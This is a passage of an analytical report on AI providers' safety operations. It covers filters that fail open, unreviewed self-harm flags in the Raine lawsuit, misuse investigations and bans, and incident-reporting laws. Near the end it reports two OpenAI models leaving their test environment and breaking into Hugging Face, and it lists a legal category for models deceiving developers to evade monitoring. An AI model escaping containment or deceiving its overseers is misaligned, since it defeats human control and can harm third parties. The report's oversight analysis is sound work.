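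Google missed such a chance in 2021. One of its programs reduces the computing quota of any internal service that consistently uses less than its share. The program received incorrect figures for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. It waited several weeks before applying the cut so that someone could intervene, but nobody received notice of it. The cut caused a significant outage.

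Engineers had paid close attention to how the program calculated quotas, but less to the usage figures it received. Falzone and Sloss report that when Google applies STPA, it often finds that people understand a controller's actions better than how it gets its information. The analysis led to changes in several other parts of the system, but none gave the quota program a new objective and error budget. This suggests that targets alone may not make a safeguard dependable.

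According to the article, an analysis takes engineers weeks, and Google has found hundreds of dangerous scenarios before they caused outages. The programme's own leaders are recommending it, and the results don't show how many of the scenarios would ever have happened. Still, the quota incident is a concrete example of a hazard that lasted for weeks and that an ordinary alert for failed requests could not have caught before the outage began.

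### Traffic served with no working filter

The method can be applied to an AI service whose filter has stopped working. The loss is an injury that a working filter would have prevented. The hazard state is that the service sends answers without a valid check, and the controller is the software that decides whether to release each answer. Its checks can be unsafe in all four ways:

| Type of unsafe action | Example |
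|---|---|
| Required action missing | The filter is down, and the software releases the answer anyway |
| Incorrect or inadequate action | The software uses a classifier built for an older model |
| Wrong time or order | The filter stops an answer after the user has read it |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | An engineer turns the filter off for a test and forgets to turn it on again; or the software keeps refusing requests after the filter has recovered |

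The four conditions for control help explain why the software might release an unchecked answer. Its only goals may be speed and availability. With asynchronous streaming, it can no longer act on text it has already sent. Its model of the filter may be wrong, so that it treats a missing result as a sign that the text is harmless. The default setting of OpenAI's guardrails toolkit encourages this mistake. Or the software may be unable to observe that the filter has stopped.

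Suppose a company opens its service on a new cloud platform that handles 1% of its billion monthly answers, and nobody connects the filter. After three weeks, seven million unchecked answers have gone out. If the filter would have stopped one in 10,000, about 700 of them were harmful. If the company had set an objective of checking 99.99% of traffic, the burn rate would have been 100, and an engineer would have received an alert within the first hour.

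This works only if the company counts its answers independently of the filter. A filter that was never connected has no record of the requests it missed, so its own logs would show that it checked everything it received. The total could come from the load balancer or the billing system.

A better fix would be to prevent the hazard by testing the filter before launch. The launch software could send a new platform several forbidden prompts and open it to customers only if the filter blocked them. The target would then be a backup in case the filter broke later.

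An analyst using STPA can list "the classifier misses a harmful answer" as an inadequate action, but not every jailbreak that would cause it. The method is better at finding missing checks and lost warnings than at finding the prompts that defeat a working classifier.

### Flags that nobody had to act on

A control needs a person or program that must respond to its signal. *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit filed in August 2025, alleges that this was missing. The plaintiffs are the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

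According to the *First Amended Complaint* by Edelson PC, the family's lawyers, OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image for signs of self-harm and other dangers. It allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although the company could stop conversations, refer messages to human reviewers and block requests for copyrighted text.

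The complaint also alleges that the last image he uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk, even though it showed preparations for suicide. That would be a failure of detection, which a better classifier might have prevented. The 377 flags would be a different kind of failure, because the software had already detected the danger. If every message received a score, the share of traffic checked was 100%. A limit on how long flags could go unreviewed would have helped only if they had gone into a queue that somebody was supposed to read.

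OpenAI disputes the family's account of the teenager's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that ChatGPT did not cause the death and directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also told the court that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used the chatbot. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context, and that the company had given the court the transcripts.

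Both sides' figures could be right. ChatGPT may have urged him to get help more than 100 times while the software flagged hundreds of messages and nothing stopped the conversations. A written rule could specify what happens after the same advice has failed ten times, and who is responsible for doing it.

But a rule that a person must read every flag would be hard to follow. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of the estimated 1.35 million users a week who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, OpenAI would need more than 5,600 full-time reviewers. Software would have to give the first response and choose which cases reach a person. It could look for changes like the alleged rise in this case from a few flags a week to more than 20.

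The courts have not settled the dispute. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined the case with 11 others in February and paused them all until a trial judge took over. OpenAI had supported coordination, and Adam Raine's father had opposed it. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter rules of product liability. Swift (2026) reported in July that the litigation could take years, in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*.

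In a related case, families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). The disputed decision here is whether to call the police, and the employee who can stop a conversation may not be the right person to make it.

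### Reliability, safety and joint ownership

A company could give responsibility for its live safeguards to its reliability team, its safety team or a team that combines both skills:

| Owner | Advantages | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability team | Responds at any hour; can reverse a release within minutes | Its availability target rewards failing open; it may not recognise a dangerous answer |
| Safety team | Knows what the filter is for and which gaps matter most | May need another team's permission to change the serving software |
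| Joint team | Understands both the filter and the service, and can change both | The same people weigh speed against safety, perhaps without anyone else knowing |

Suppose a filter starts timing out at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and the service fails open, letting traffic through unchecked. A reliability engineer with only the usual targets gets no alert, because the service is still returning fast answers and success codes. A safety specialist with a target for the share of traffic checked gets an alert, but may have to wake a colleague from another team to change the service. An engineer on a joint team gets the alert and can make the affected models refuse requests until the filter recovers.

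Anthropic's postings mostly describe joint ownership. The May posting places its engineer "at the seam" between the Safeguards organisation and the Cloud Inference team, and makes them responsible for on-call work and postmortems. It says that strong candidates may be senior enough to decide between latency and safety "without escalation". That would save time in an emergency, but it would be a poor way to make a lasting decision, such as halving the filter's time limit, because a manager might never learn that the company had accepted more unchecked answers. The engineer could make the change at once and record it, and someone without a latency target could review it the next day.

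Responsibility without authority is a more serious problem. The manager in the June posting is responsible for ensuring that teams define and meet the objectives, but must rely on influence with partner teams such as Inference, "where you don't have direct authority". Programme managers often work this way, and it may be enough when everyone agrees. But if the Inference team is about to launch and the safeguards have missed their target, the manager can report the miss but may not be able to stop the launch. The engineer in the August posting can at least roll a safeguard back. The manager in the January posting is responsible for "driving go/no-go calls", which could mean making the decision or only organising the meeting. None of the postings specifies who decides when teams disagree.

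Error budgets could hold both teams accountable. GitLab counts failed requests against the error budget of the group that owns the feature. An AI company could likewise count each unchecked answer against the budget of the team whose change let it through, whether that team builds classifiers or runs the models. If the Inference team shortened a time limit and a million answers skipped the filter, it would have to stop its releases and fix the fault.

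The people closest to the live service should have the authority to act. Nolan notes that feedback takes longer to reach each higher level of management, which makes control from the top less effective. The engineer on call should therefore be able to block unfiltered traffic without asking anyone. Continuing to serve it should require approval from a named senior manager who has no launch that depends on the decision.

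## How providers respond to misuse

In a misuse incident, the engineer on call often has nothing to repair. Suppose a fraudster pays for an account and has a model write emails in a bank's name. The servers are up and the filter has checked every answer, but a pensioner who has never heard of the provider loses her savings. The provider has to find the fraudster, cut off his access and work out what else he did, and he may still open a new account the same evening.

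### Outages and misuse incidents compared

A misuse incident differs from an outage at almost every point:

| | Outage | Misuse incident |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | Usually a change to the system; sometimes a hardware or network failure | A person's decision to use the service for harm |
| Who notices | Monitoring software, often within minutes, or customers | Classifiers, investigators, other companies, researchers or victims, sometimes after weeks |
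| What containment means | Stopping the errors | Cutting off every account and key the person controls |
| Whether rollback helps | Usually, if a recent change caused it | Only if a recent change weakened a safeguard |
| Who is hurt | Customers who cannot use the service | Often people with no connection to the provider |
| When it ends | When the indicator returns to normal | Often unclear, because the person may come back |

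These differences exist mainly because a misuse incident involves an adversary. Unlike a repaired server, a banned fraudster has good reason to look for another way in and learns something from each ban.

Victims of misuse may not know which company's model was involved. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a China-based studio that used Claude in April 2026 to play more than 4,700 invented people on its dating apps. Over two weeks, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users who had signed up for a dating app that promised human matches. These users were not Anthropic's customers, so they had no reason to complain to Anthropic. A reviewer who sampled single exchanges would probably have missed the problem, because each one looked like ordinary role-play.

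### The response step by step

Anthropic has a dedicated team for such cases. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share.

Anthropic detects misuse through its own tools and enforcement staff, partner companies and public sources. The September report covers nine influence operations, which are covert attempts to manipulate public opinion. Anthropic found seven of them itself. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence, led Anthropic to an operation in the Central African Republic. A tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on its own platform led Anthropic to one in Kenya.

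OpenAI also depends on outside help. Its investigation of a Cambodian scam network began with a lead from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Competitors may well know about misuse that a company has missed, whereas they rarely need to tell it that its servers are down. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that misuse is seldom limited to one platform, and that people may use different AI models at different stages.

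Investigators then try to establish what the person did and how. Each AI company sees only part of an operation. Anthropic can see people preparing an influence campaign but not what happens once their posts are online, so its staff turn to public reporting and data from other platforms. Investigators also need stored conversations, which privacy protections may limit. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* advises organisations to reconcile their privacy settings with investigators' needs before an incident occurs.

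Attribution means working out who is behind the activity. Reviewing an outage means finding its cause, which doesn't require identifying a culprit. In misuse cases, a name lets the provider ban an organisation's accounts together instead of one at a time. Anthropic often qualifies its conclusions. It has "high confidence" that two groups of Iranian accounts belonged to domestic security bodies, but only "low confidence" that someone who tried to recruit informants in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security. In five cases of biological research, it withheld the scientists' names and institutions. It does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and publicity could have put them in danger.

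Anthropic disrupts operations by banning the accounts involved, and in its weapons cases it defines "disrupted" as having banned every account it could link to the actor. An operation may still continue after the bans. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The ban stopped him from using Claude for further engineering, but the platform could keep working because it runs on the customer's own computers with other models. By contrast, Anthropic found a commercial surveillance project aimed at Iran and the Gulf while it was still a pilot, and saw no evidence that anyone had used its later stages on real targets.

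Providers can respond to misuse by strengthening their safeguards, much as they make repairs after an outage. Anthropic, for example, has added classifiers for weapons development and for patterns it saw in particular misuse operations. Providers can also share information about misuse, which is less familiar work for reliability engineers. Providers report outages to their customers on a status page, but they may have to send a misuse warning to a competitor, a government or a victim who has never used the service.

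OpenAI also bans accounts that break its rules and, where appropriate, shares what it has learned with partners, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). By October 2025, it had reported on more than 40 networks in about 20 months. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, under the headings of actor, behaviour and impact. OpenAI placed their activity in the lowest of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads. Anthropic also uses this scale, which helps investigators compare the reach of different campaigns but does not measure how quickly a provider responded.

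Some of Google's public reporting focuses on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic notes that Google published a tracker of hostile distillation earlier in 2026.

Microsoft gives the clearest timetable, in guidance for any organisation that runs AI systems:

| Stage | Time | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Contain | First hour | Block known harmful inputs, turn on filters, restrict access |
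| Broaden | First 24 hours | Extend the blocks to related variants |
| Fix at source | Days or weeks | Update classifiers, adjust the model, change the wider system |

Staff keep watching after each stage because a model's answers vary, so one successful test cannot confirm a repair. Microsoft also wants responders to be able to take at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, even if they don't yet know the cause. It recommends rotating staff and giving them regular breaks because, unlike most engineers restoring a database, they may spend days reading disturbing material.

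Microsoft puts containment before investigation, whereas Anthropic puts disruption fourth in its list. Anthropic's order is less rigid in practice, and in its best-known case the company banned accounts while still investigating.

### Where general incident guidance fits

The usual American reference for incident response is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines an incident as either something that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, or a violation, or imminent threat of violation, of laws, security rules or "acceptable use policies".

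A fraudster who uses his own paid account meets only the second definition, because he has not broken into anything. NIST's examples all involve attacks on systems, accounts or software, such as ransomware and stolen administrator passwords. Its guidance can cover misuse but is mainly about other incidents.

The guidance has six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation and improvement, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. They match Anthropic's steps only in part:

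| Anthropic's step | Closest NIST function | Counterpart in an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Detect | An alert about errors or latency |
| Investigate | Detect and Respond | Diagnosis |
| Attribute | None by name | None |
| Disrupt | Respond | Rolling back a release or moving traffic |
| Strengthen | Govern, Identify and Protect | Repairs after a postmortem |
| Share | Respond | A status page for customers, but no warning to competitors or strangers |
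| No separate step | Recover | Restoring the service |

Anthropic probably has no recovery step because its service never went down. But a customer whose key was stolen still needs a new one, and a customer banned by mistake needs their account back. A recovery step would make someone responsible for both.

Nelson and colleagues also write that in 2012 companies finished most incident responses within a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months. Companies should therefore share lessons as soon as they learn them, instead of waiting until recovery is complete. This advice suits misuse, which may have no clear end.

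NIST has begun to treat misuse separately. At a May 2026 workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, distinguished attacks on AI systems from harm caused by the use or malfunction of AI. They asked whether existing guidance was sufficient and announced a plan to write recommendations for misuse and malfunction.

Much of the AI-specific guidance concerns attacks on AI systems. For example, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Defending AI Systems* presents the coalition's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) as a way for security teams to protect such systems from emerging threats. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that a company that cannot tell how far an AI incident extends may shut down more of its system than necessary. In a case of misuse, a complete shutdown would stop the fraudster but also cut off every legitimate user.

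### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an espionage operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

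The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Its staff used Claude to analyse the large amount of data. The company then improved its classifiers and began developing ways to detect this type of attack earlier. It made the case public in November, about two months after detecting the attack.

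Anthropic did not publish when the group started. It acknowledges that the group went unnoticed long enough to launch the campaign, and that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. The group could have been active for days or months before then. Outsiders also cannot tell whether most of the bans came on the first day or the tenth.

A ten-day outage would be disastrous. The ten-day investigation is not comparable, because the harmful activity may have ended long before the investigation did. But some organisations had already lost data, and banning the accounts could not recover it.

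### Stolen keys and returning users in 2026

The September report covers operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, criminals broke into a company and took another customer's API key, the secret code that identifies a customer's software to the service. They used it for roughly three weeks against other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic suspects the criminals were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. Anthropic says its own systems were not compromised.

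A stolen key makes an innocent customer look responsible and may leave them with the bill. Revoking the key stops the criminals, but it also stops the customer's own software until someone installs a new one. Containing the misuse can therefore cause a small outage, which a quick call to the customer would shorten.

Three weeks is a very long time compared with how long these attacks can take. In one case from the same group, an attacker went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Even a team that met Microsoft's 60-minute target would have helped that victim only if it had declared an incident within the first two hours.

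A French-speaking activist ran another campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. Anthropic tracked 42 targets, including European political parties and media outlets, and found that the activist had gained internal access to at least 14.

Other cases show how little a ban may achieve by itself. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave Claude access to life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Some of the researchers were working on dangerous viruses. The operator returned within days and resumed development within weeks. In a separate case, Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba and to large-scale distillation, but the traffic quickly moved to another group of accounts.

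Anthropic also reports its own failures. In one of three linked surveillance cases in China, Claude complied with requests over many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

Outsiders have confirmed parts of some cases. For example, journalists at Forbidden Stories had described a similar surveillance product in 2023. But CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* relies on Anthropic's own account of the operations, and outsiders would have difficulty checking when the company first noticed them or how quickly it acted.

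### What a provider could time

A provider could measure three intervals for each misuse incident:

- time to detect, from the first harmful use until staff or software recognise it
- time to contain, from detection until the provider cuts off the last known account or key
- time to return, from the ban until the same person is next known to use the service

The first two add up to the period in which the person could do harm:

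exposure = time to detect + time to contain

Suppose a fraudster starts on 1 March and a classifier flags one of his accounts on 9 March. The provider bans that account the same day but does not find his last account until 14 March. Detection took eight days, containment took five, and exposure lasted 13. If the provider measured containment only up to the first ban, it would report same-day containment.

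The published cases give only fragments of these intervals:

| Case | Time to detect | Time to contain | Time to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Not published | Bans during a ten-day investigation | Not published |
| Key used by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Part of about three weeks | Part of about three weeks | Not published |
| Activist with stolen keys | Part of a month | Part of a month | Not published |
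| Platform for life-science researchers | Not published | Bans at the end of an investigation in May | Days |

The durations for the stolen keys cover the whole period of use, so readers can't tell from them how much time passed before Anthropic noticed, or whether Anthropic or the key's owner shut off each key. OpenAI's June 2026 report gives no response times. The most useful addition would be three dates for each case: when the harmful use began, when the provider noticed it, and when the provider cut off the last account.

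A provider's average time to detect misuse could mislead in a way that outage figures seldom do. Suppose a provider faces ten misuse operations. It detects five after two days each and never finds the rest, so its average is two days. It then improves its classifiers. When it faces ten similar operations, it detects five after two days each and the harder five after 40 days each. Its average rises to 21 days, although it now detects all ten operations instead of five.

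The time to return has the same weakness. If 60 of 100 banned people come back within a month and the provider recognises 15 of them, it will report that 15% returned. With a worse detector, it would report a lower rate, which would look better. OpenAI has found a probable Russian influence operation returning after an earlier disruption, but such reports include only the returns someone noticed.

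A provider should therefore publish the times together with the number of cases, the slowest cases and the share of cases whose start date is unknown. It could also test itself by having staff open accounts and imitate known kinds of misuse. It would then know exactly when each test began and could count the tests it failed to detect.

### What 832 banned accounts can reveal

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studies 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compares 13,873 observed actions with a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques and gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

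The score is the sum of the threat the person poses, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible impact. Guru and colleagues chose addition because multiplication would give a score of zero whenever one factor was zero. A person who had built working malware but had no known victim would then seem harmless. The disadvantage is that a high score does not mean an attack was likely to succeed.

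Their results matter for deciding which case to investigate first. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign scored 100, compared with an average of 46.8, although it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts did. Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score. A team that ranked cases by the attacker's skill or number of techniques could leave the most serious one in the middle of the queue.

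The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise, and it could in principle explain all of it. The odds of an account having at least a medium score rose from 0.50 (0.335 ÷ 0.665) to 1.28 (0.561 ÷ 0.439). The same rise would have occurred with no change in users if Anthropic had become about 2.5 times as likely to find and document the riskier accounts, relative to the low-risk ones. Guru and colleagues also saw more people seeking help with the later stages of an attack, which they take as a sign of a real change.

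The 832 accounts were also a selected group, because the researchers included only those with enough detail to analyse. The January edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million bans for July to December 2025, which falls entirely within the study period. The sample is therefore less than 0.06% of the accounts Anthropic banned during the study period, and most of those bans were presumably unrelated to cyberattacks.

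Case reports are even less suitable for estimating a rate. Anthropic states that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose them because they were notable and novel. If next year's report contains twice as many, misuse may have doubled, or Anthropic may have hired more investigators or published more of its cases. OpenAI's count of 40 networks has the same problem.

One search in the September report comes closer to a rate. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 biology research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could also have had harmful uses. The search covered a fixed period and a defined group, so Anthropic could repeat it and compare the results. A rate would also require the number of users examined and a firm count of the worrying projects.

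### Wrongful bans and appeals

When a provider bans the wrong person, it causes an outage for that customer. A week without access is 10,080 minutes, about 233 times the 43.2 minutes of downtime that a 99.9% availability objective allows in 30 days. The provider's availability figure may not change, because its servers are still working and the customer's refused requests may not count as valid.

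Anthropic's ban figures rose sharply in 2026. The table draws on Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), the January figures and the July edition of the same page. The appeal figures for late 2025 come from a developer's article, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, which repeats the company's numbers.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
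|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In between, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals for the first half of 2025.

From late 2025 to early 2026, Anthropic's bans rose about eightfold and its overturned bans about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes for each account it banned, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. Some appeals may also concern bans from an earlier period. The totals include people who signed up from unsupported countries or broke other terms, so not all 11.4 million bans were for harmful use. Many of the banned accounts may also be throwaways that a few operators created in bulk.

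The 42,000 overturned bans are also not a full count of mistakes, because only about 3.5% of banned accounts appealed. If 1% of the other 11 million bans were wrong, that would add 110,000 mistakes. Rechecking a random sample of all bans, appealed or not, would give a better estimate.

According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, a user who wants to appeal a ban has to log in with the banned account and fill in a form. The Safeguards team can then investigate further, and Anthropic promises to reply as soon as it can. Individual users banned under its usage policy can still export their data, so they can keep their old conversations. A ban may be more urgent for a business, because it can cut off the whole organisation.

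Meeting a target for answering appeals would take a moderate number of people. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take 46 people working eight hours every day, including weekends. Complex cases would take longer, though software could put businesses and people with urgent needs first.

At Meta, software can handle both the ban and the appeal. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with her husband on Facebook and Instagram and had nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged her accounts for fraud and deception. A week after she appealed, an automated reply rejected the appeal and told her she could not ask for another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let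 a human review appeals.

Meta replies that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also says that the five bans the New York Times asked about came from its older tools. Even if those improvements are real, they may still leave many people without a remedy. If staff wrongly acted in nine of every 100 cases, tools that made 13% fewer mistakes would still wrongly act in nearly eight.

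A wrongful ban can also punish someone who is already a victim. After hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group in New York, Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. The owner of a stolen API key could face a similar accusation, so investigators should check for theft before they treat the owner as the culprit.

### Acting at once or watching longer

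A provider that finds one harmful account has to decide whether to ban it immediately or watch it to find the operator's other accounts. An early ban protects the next victim, but it also warns the operator, who may abandon habits that would have led investigators to those accounts.

Suppose a scam network has ten accounts, all equally harmful, and the provider has found one. After the first ban, any account that investigators have missed keeps running for another 14 days. The harm can be counted in account-days, where one account active for one day is one account-day:

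| Decision | Accounts in the first ban | Account-days before it | Account-days after it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban at once | 1 | 0 | 126 | 126 |
| Watch for three days and find eight | 8 | 30 | 28 | 58 |
| Watch for three days and find three | 3 | 30 | 98 | 128 |

Compared with acting immediately, watching more than halves the harm if it reveals most of the network, but slightly increases the harm if it reveals only three accounts. Investigators have to choose before they know how many accounts they will find.

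The calculation also leaves out the provider's responsibility for what happens during the three days of watching. Someone who loses money on the second day could fairly ask why the company let a known fraudster continue. If the misuse involves a threat to someone's life or help with a weapon, even a small chance of harm during those days would outweigh almost anything investigators might learn.

A provider can often stop the harm without ending its investigation. In the life-science case, Anthropic's staff investigated who was behind exchanges about one dangerous virus that a classifier had already blocked. In the espionage case, the company banned accounts as it found them and continued investigating with the data it had. Stored records make this possible, so the argument for watching live activity is strongest when the records are poor.

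Acting quickly on weak evidence increases the risk of a wrongful ban, so a temporary restriction is a reasonable alternative. Anthropic can ask a user to verify their identity when it sees signs such as unauthorised resale, and it bans those who fail. A provider could also pause an agent's ability to send emails for a day while leaving the rest of the account open. There is less reason to wait when a key has been stolen, because the provider can revoke it, call the owner and keep searching the logs.

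## When an incident has to be reported outside the company

Providers announce outages on public status pages, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose which misuse cases to publish, often months later. But California, New York and the European Union have passed laws under which developers of the most powerful models must tell a government office about certain incidents. Providers also report some users to the police, mostly by choice. (US federal law separately requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they find.)

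### What the three laws require

The California law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and this results in death or injury.
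- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

A risk is catastrophic if it meets two conditions. The first is that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The second is that the model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

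New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) borrows these definitions. Developers will have 72 hours to report, instead of California's 15 days, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DWT.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets deadlines in days that depend on the type of harm. Providers may follow the code or show in another way that they comply with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

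| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | The four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four kinds | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious cybersecurity breach, a death, or serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, if the model directly or indirectly led to it |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | In the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death and 15 for the rest |
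| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent risks, as in California | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| In force in December 2026 | Yes, since January 2026 | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 | The Act's duty applies and the Commission can enforce it; the code is voluntary |
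| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU fines became available on 2 August 2026. The American fines for failing to report apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although smaller developers have the same duty to report. A $1 million fine in California is therefore at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the state can fine.

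California already accepts confidential reports from developers and the public through an online portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The state will publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, and New York will follow a year later. Until California publishes its first totals, outsiders can't tell how many reports it has received.

The EU's AI Office is new to enforcement. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for the most capable models.

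The EU may also hear about an incident at the same time as everyone else. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from "a company blog post", the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). OpenAI may still have been within the code's five-day reporting deadline when it published the post.

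### One death and one long fraud

If a man died by suicide after a chatbot had encouraged him for weeks, California law would not require the provider to report his death. One death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe, nobody stole the model's weights, and the developer did not lose control of the model in any ordinary sense. The 24-hour rule would not have applied while he was alive either, because it covers only imminent dangers from an event that is already a critical safety incident. The result will be the same under New York's law.

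Under the EU code, the provider would probably have to report the death within ten days of learning that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model contributed is enough. The provider could object that the code covers only risks specific to the most advanced models, and that a much weaker chatbot could have given the same answers. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, notes that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. The Commission's draft guidance on what counts as a serious incident doesn't settle the question, because it applies only to a separate duty for "high-risk" systems, according to Freshfields. The EU has postponed the rules for those systems until December 2027 or August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). But the code lists "a death of a person", so a cautious provider would report it.

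Suppose a fraudster uses a model for eight months to write emails in a bank's name, and 10,000 people lose $2,000 each. The losses total $20 million, or 2% of the California threshold. To exceed it at $2,000 each, he would need more than 500,000 victims, and a court would have to treat the whole campaign as a single incident. Even then, the law would cover the theft only if the model had acted without meaningful human oversight, and a fraudster who directs the work provides that oversight. The law therefore does not cover much deliberate misuse, however large the losses.

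In the EU, the same fraud might count as serious harm to property, which would have to be reported within 15 days, but the code doesn't settle whether 10,000 moderate losses add up to one serious harm. The rule is clearer for cyberattacks, and a provider that followed the code and discovered something like the 2025 espionage campaign would have five days to tell the AI Office. Anthropic told the public about that campaign about two months after detecting it.

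All these deadlines depend on what the company knows. If it notices the fraud only in the eighth month, it still has the full 15 days to report it, and if it never connects the emails to its model, it never has to report them. New York's wording is a little stricter, because the 72 hours can start once the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief", even if no manager has formally declared an incident.

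The code goes further by requiring providers to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents. Their reports must include start and end dates, or the best available estimates, so the AI Office could calculate how long an incident lasted before the provider noticed it. The provider must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved.

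### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge account

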